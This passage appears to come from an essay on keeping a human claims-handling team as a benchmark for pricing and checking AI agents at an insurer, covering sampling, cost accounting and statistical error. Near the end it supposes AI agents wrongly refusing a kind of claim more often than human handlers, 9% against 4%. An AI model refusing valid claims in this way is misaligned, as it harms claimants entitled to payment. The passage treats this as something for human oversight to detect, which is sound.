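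A simple lottery is unreliable with small samples. If one claim in five involves a dispute, a random sample of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of containing no disputes. In the earlier example, where people charged £80 for ordinary claims and £180 for disputed ones, the benchmark would then be near £80 instead of £100. The insurer can avoid this by randomly drawing four claims from the ordinary ones and one from the disputed ones. It needs to sort the claims by something the first report already records, such as whether the two drivers blame each other, so that neither side can influence the sorting.

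The claims given to the human team should come from the current year and include new kinds of claim. If a manufacturer starts selling a car with sensors in every panel, the team should get its share of claims for those cars, even though the first few will be slow and expensive to handle. It should also use the current forms and rules. Otherwise its figures will gradually go out of date but still be expensive to produce.

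The people in the team should not use AI agents, and the insurer has to define what that rules out. They can safely use a calculator or search the policy database, but they should not give an AI agent a photograph of a damaged car to value, because any fault in the agent's valuations would then affect both sides of the comparison. The insurer could provide a list of permitted software and check the team's computers against it. METR's difficulty in recruiting programmers to work without AI suggests that the insurer should expect to pay extra.

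Someone other than the AI supplier must run the human team and keep its accounts. Preferably, that person should not be the manager who chose the supplier, who may want the choice to look good. The accounts need a fixed rule for overheads because shared costs can be divided in different ways, which is why TVA's dams caused so much argument. If £20 of the £100 cost of handling a claim is rent and software, moving that £20 to another department's budget would make the human team look a fifth cheaper without saving anything. The insurer's choice of rule matters less than applying the same rule every year.

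The unit's staff need enough work to stay in practice, and enough job security that they gain nothing by making their figures look good. A multi-year contract with pay that doesn't depend on the comparison would help, though it might also make the team complacent. An auditor could partly address this by checking a few of the team's files each year. This is easier than auditing AI agents, because a former claims handler knows how long a human valuation should take.

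Some of these rules conflict. A small sample saves money but leaves staff out of practice, and secure jobs protect honest reporting but may reduce effort. An insurer that can't afford to give one good handler enough work would probably do better to buy a share of someone else's team than to keep a nominal one that settles five claims a year.

### When people cost ten times as much

The most serious objection to keeping a human-run unit is that a very expensive human team may no longer reveal much about AI agents. The human cost is only an upper limit, so a supplier charging £150 a claim would look cheap next to people who cost £500, even if AI agents could do the work for £50.

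The objection is largely right about the level of the bill. To work back from £500 to £50, the insurer has to know that people cost ten times as much as AI agents. If it knows only that they cost between 8 and 12 times as much, the lowest possible AI cost could be from about £42 to £62.50. A bill of £60 could then be justified or about £18 too high. The ratio also changes whenever AI agents become cheaper, and the insurer can't measure that change from the human team's costs.

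For changes in difficulty, the answer depends on how they affect people and AI agents. If the team settles 400 claims a year, its average cost has an error of 2%, or £10, and the change from one year to the next has an error of about £14. Suppose more complicated accidents make every claim take 20% more work, for people and AI agents alike. The team's cost then rises from £500 to £600, which the insurer will easily notice. It can infer that the AI agents' lowest possible cost has also risen by about 20%, from £50 to £60. The tenfold difference in cost doesn't affect this inference, because both costs rise in proportion.

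Suppose instead that garages start charging £10 for a damage report, which both people and AI agents have to buy. The AI agents' lowest possible cost again rises from £50 to £60, but the human team's cost rises only from £500 to £510. With an error of £14, the insurer can't detect the rise from the totals. If people had cost £100 a claim, the error would have been about £3, and the £10 rise would have been clear. An insurer that records each expense can still find the new charge, so a costly team should report its costs item by item. But shocks that affect only computing won't appear in the human team's accounts.

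The objection is weaker for results, because a claims handler's cost has no bearing on whether she was right to pay a claim. If all the AI suppliers wrongly refuse the same kind of claim, comparing them with one another won't reveal the error, but a human team given a random sample of claims may reveal it by paying claims of that kind.

Suppose AI agents refuse 9% of claims and the human team refuses 4%. The insurer can use this difference to decide where to look, and then have an independent expert examine some of the refused claims. The difference alone doesn't establish who is right, since the people may be missing fraud that the agents catch. A sample of 50 claims would be too small to detect the difference reliably. The team would refuse about two of them, and it would have a 16% chance of refusing two or fewer even if its true rate were 9%, the same as the agents'. With 400 claims,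 it would refuse about 16, and the chance of it refusing so few if its true rate were 9% would be less than one in a thousand.
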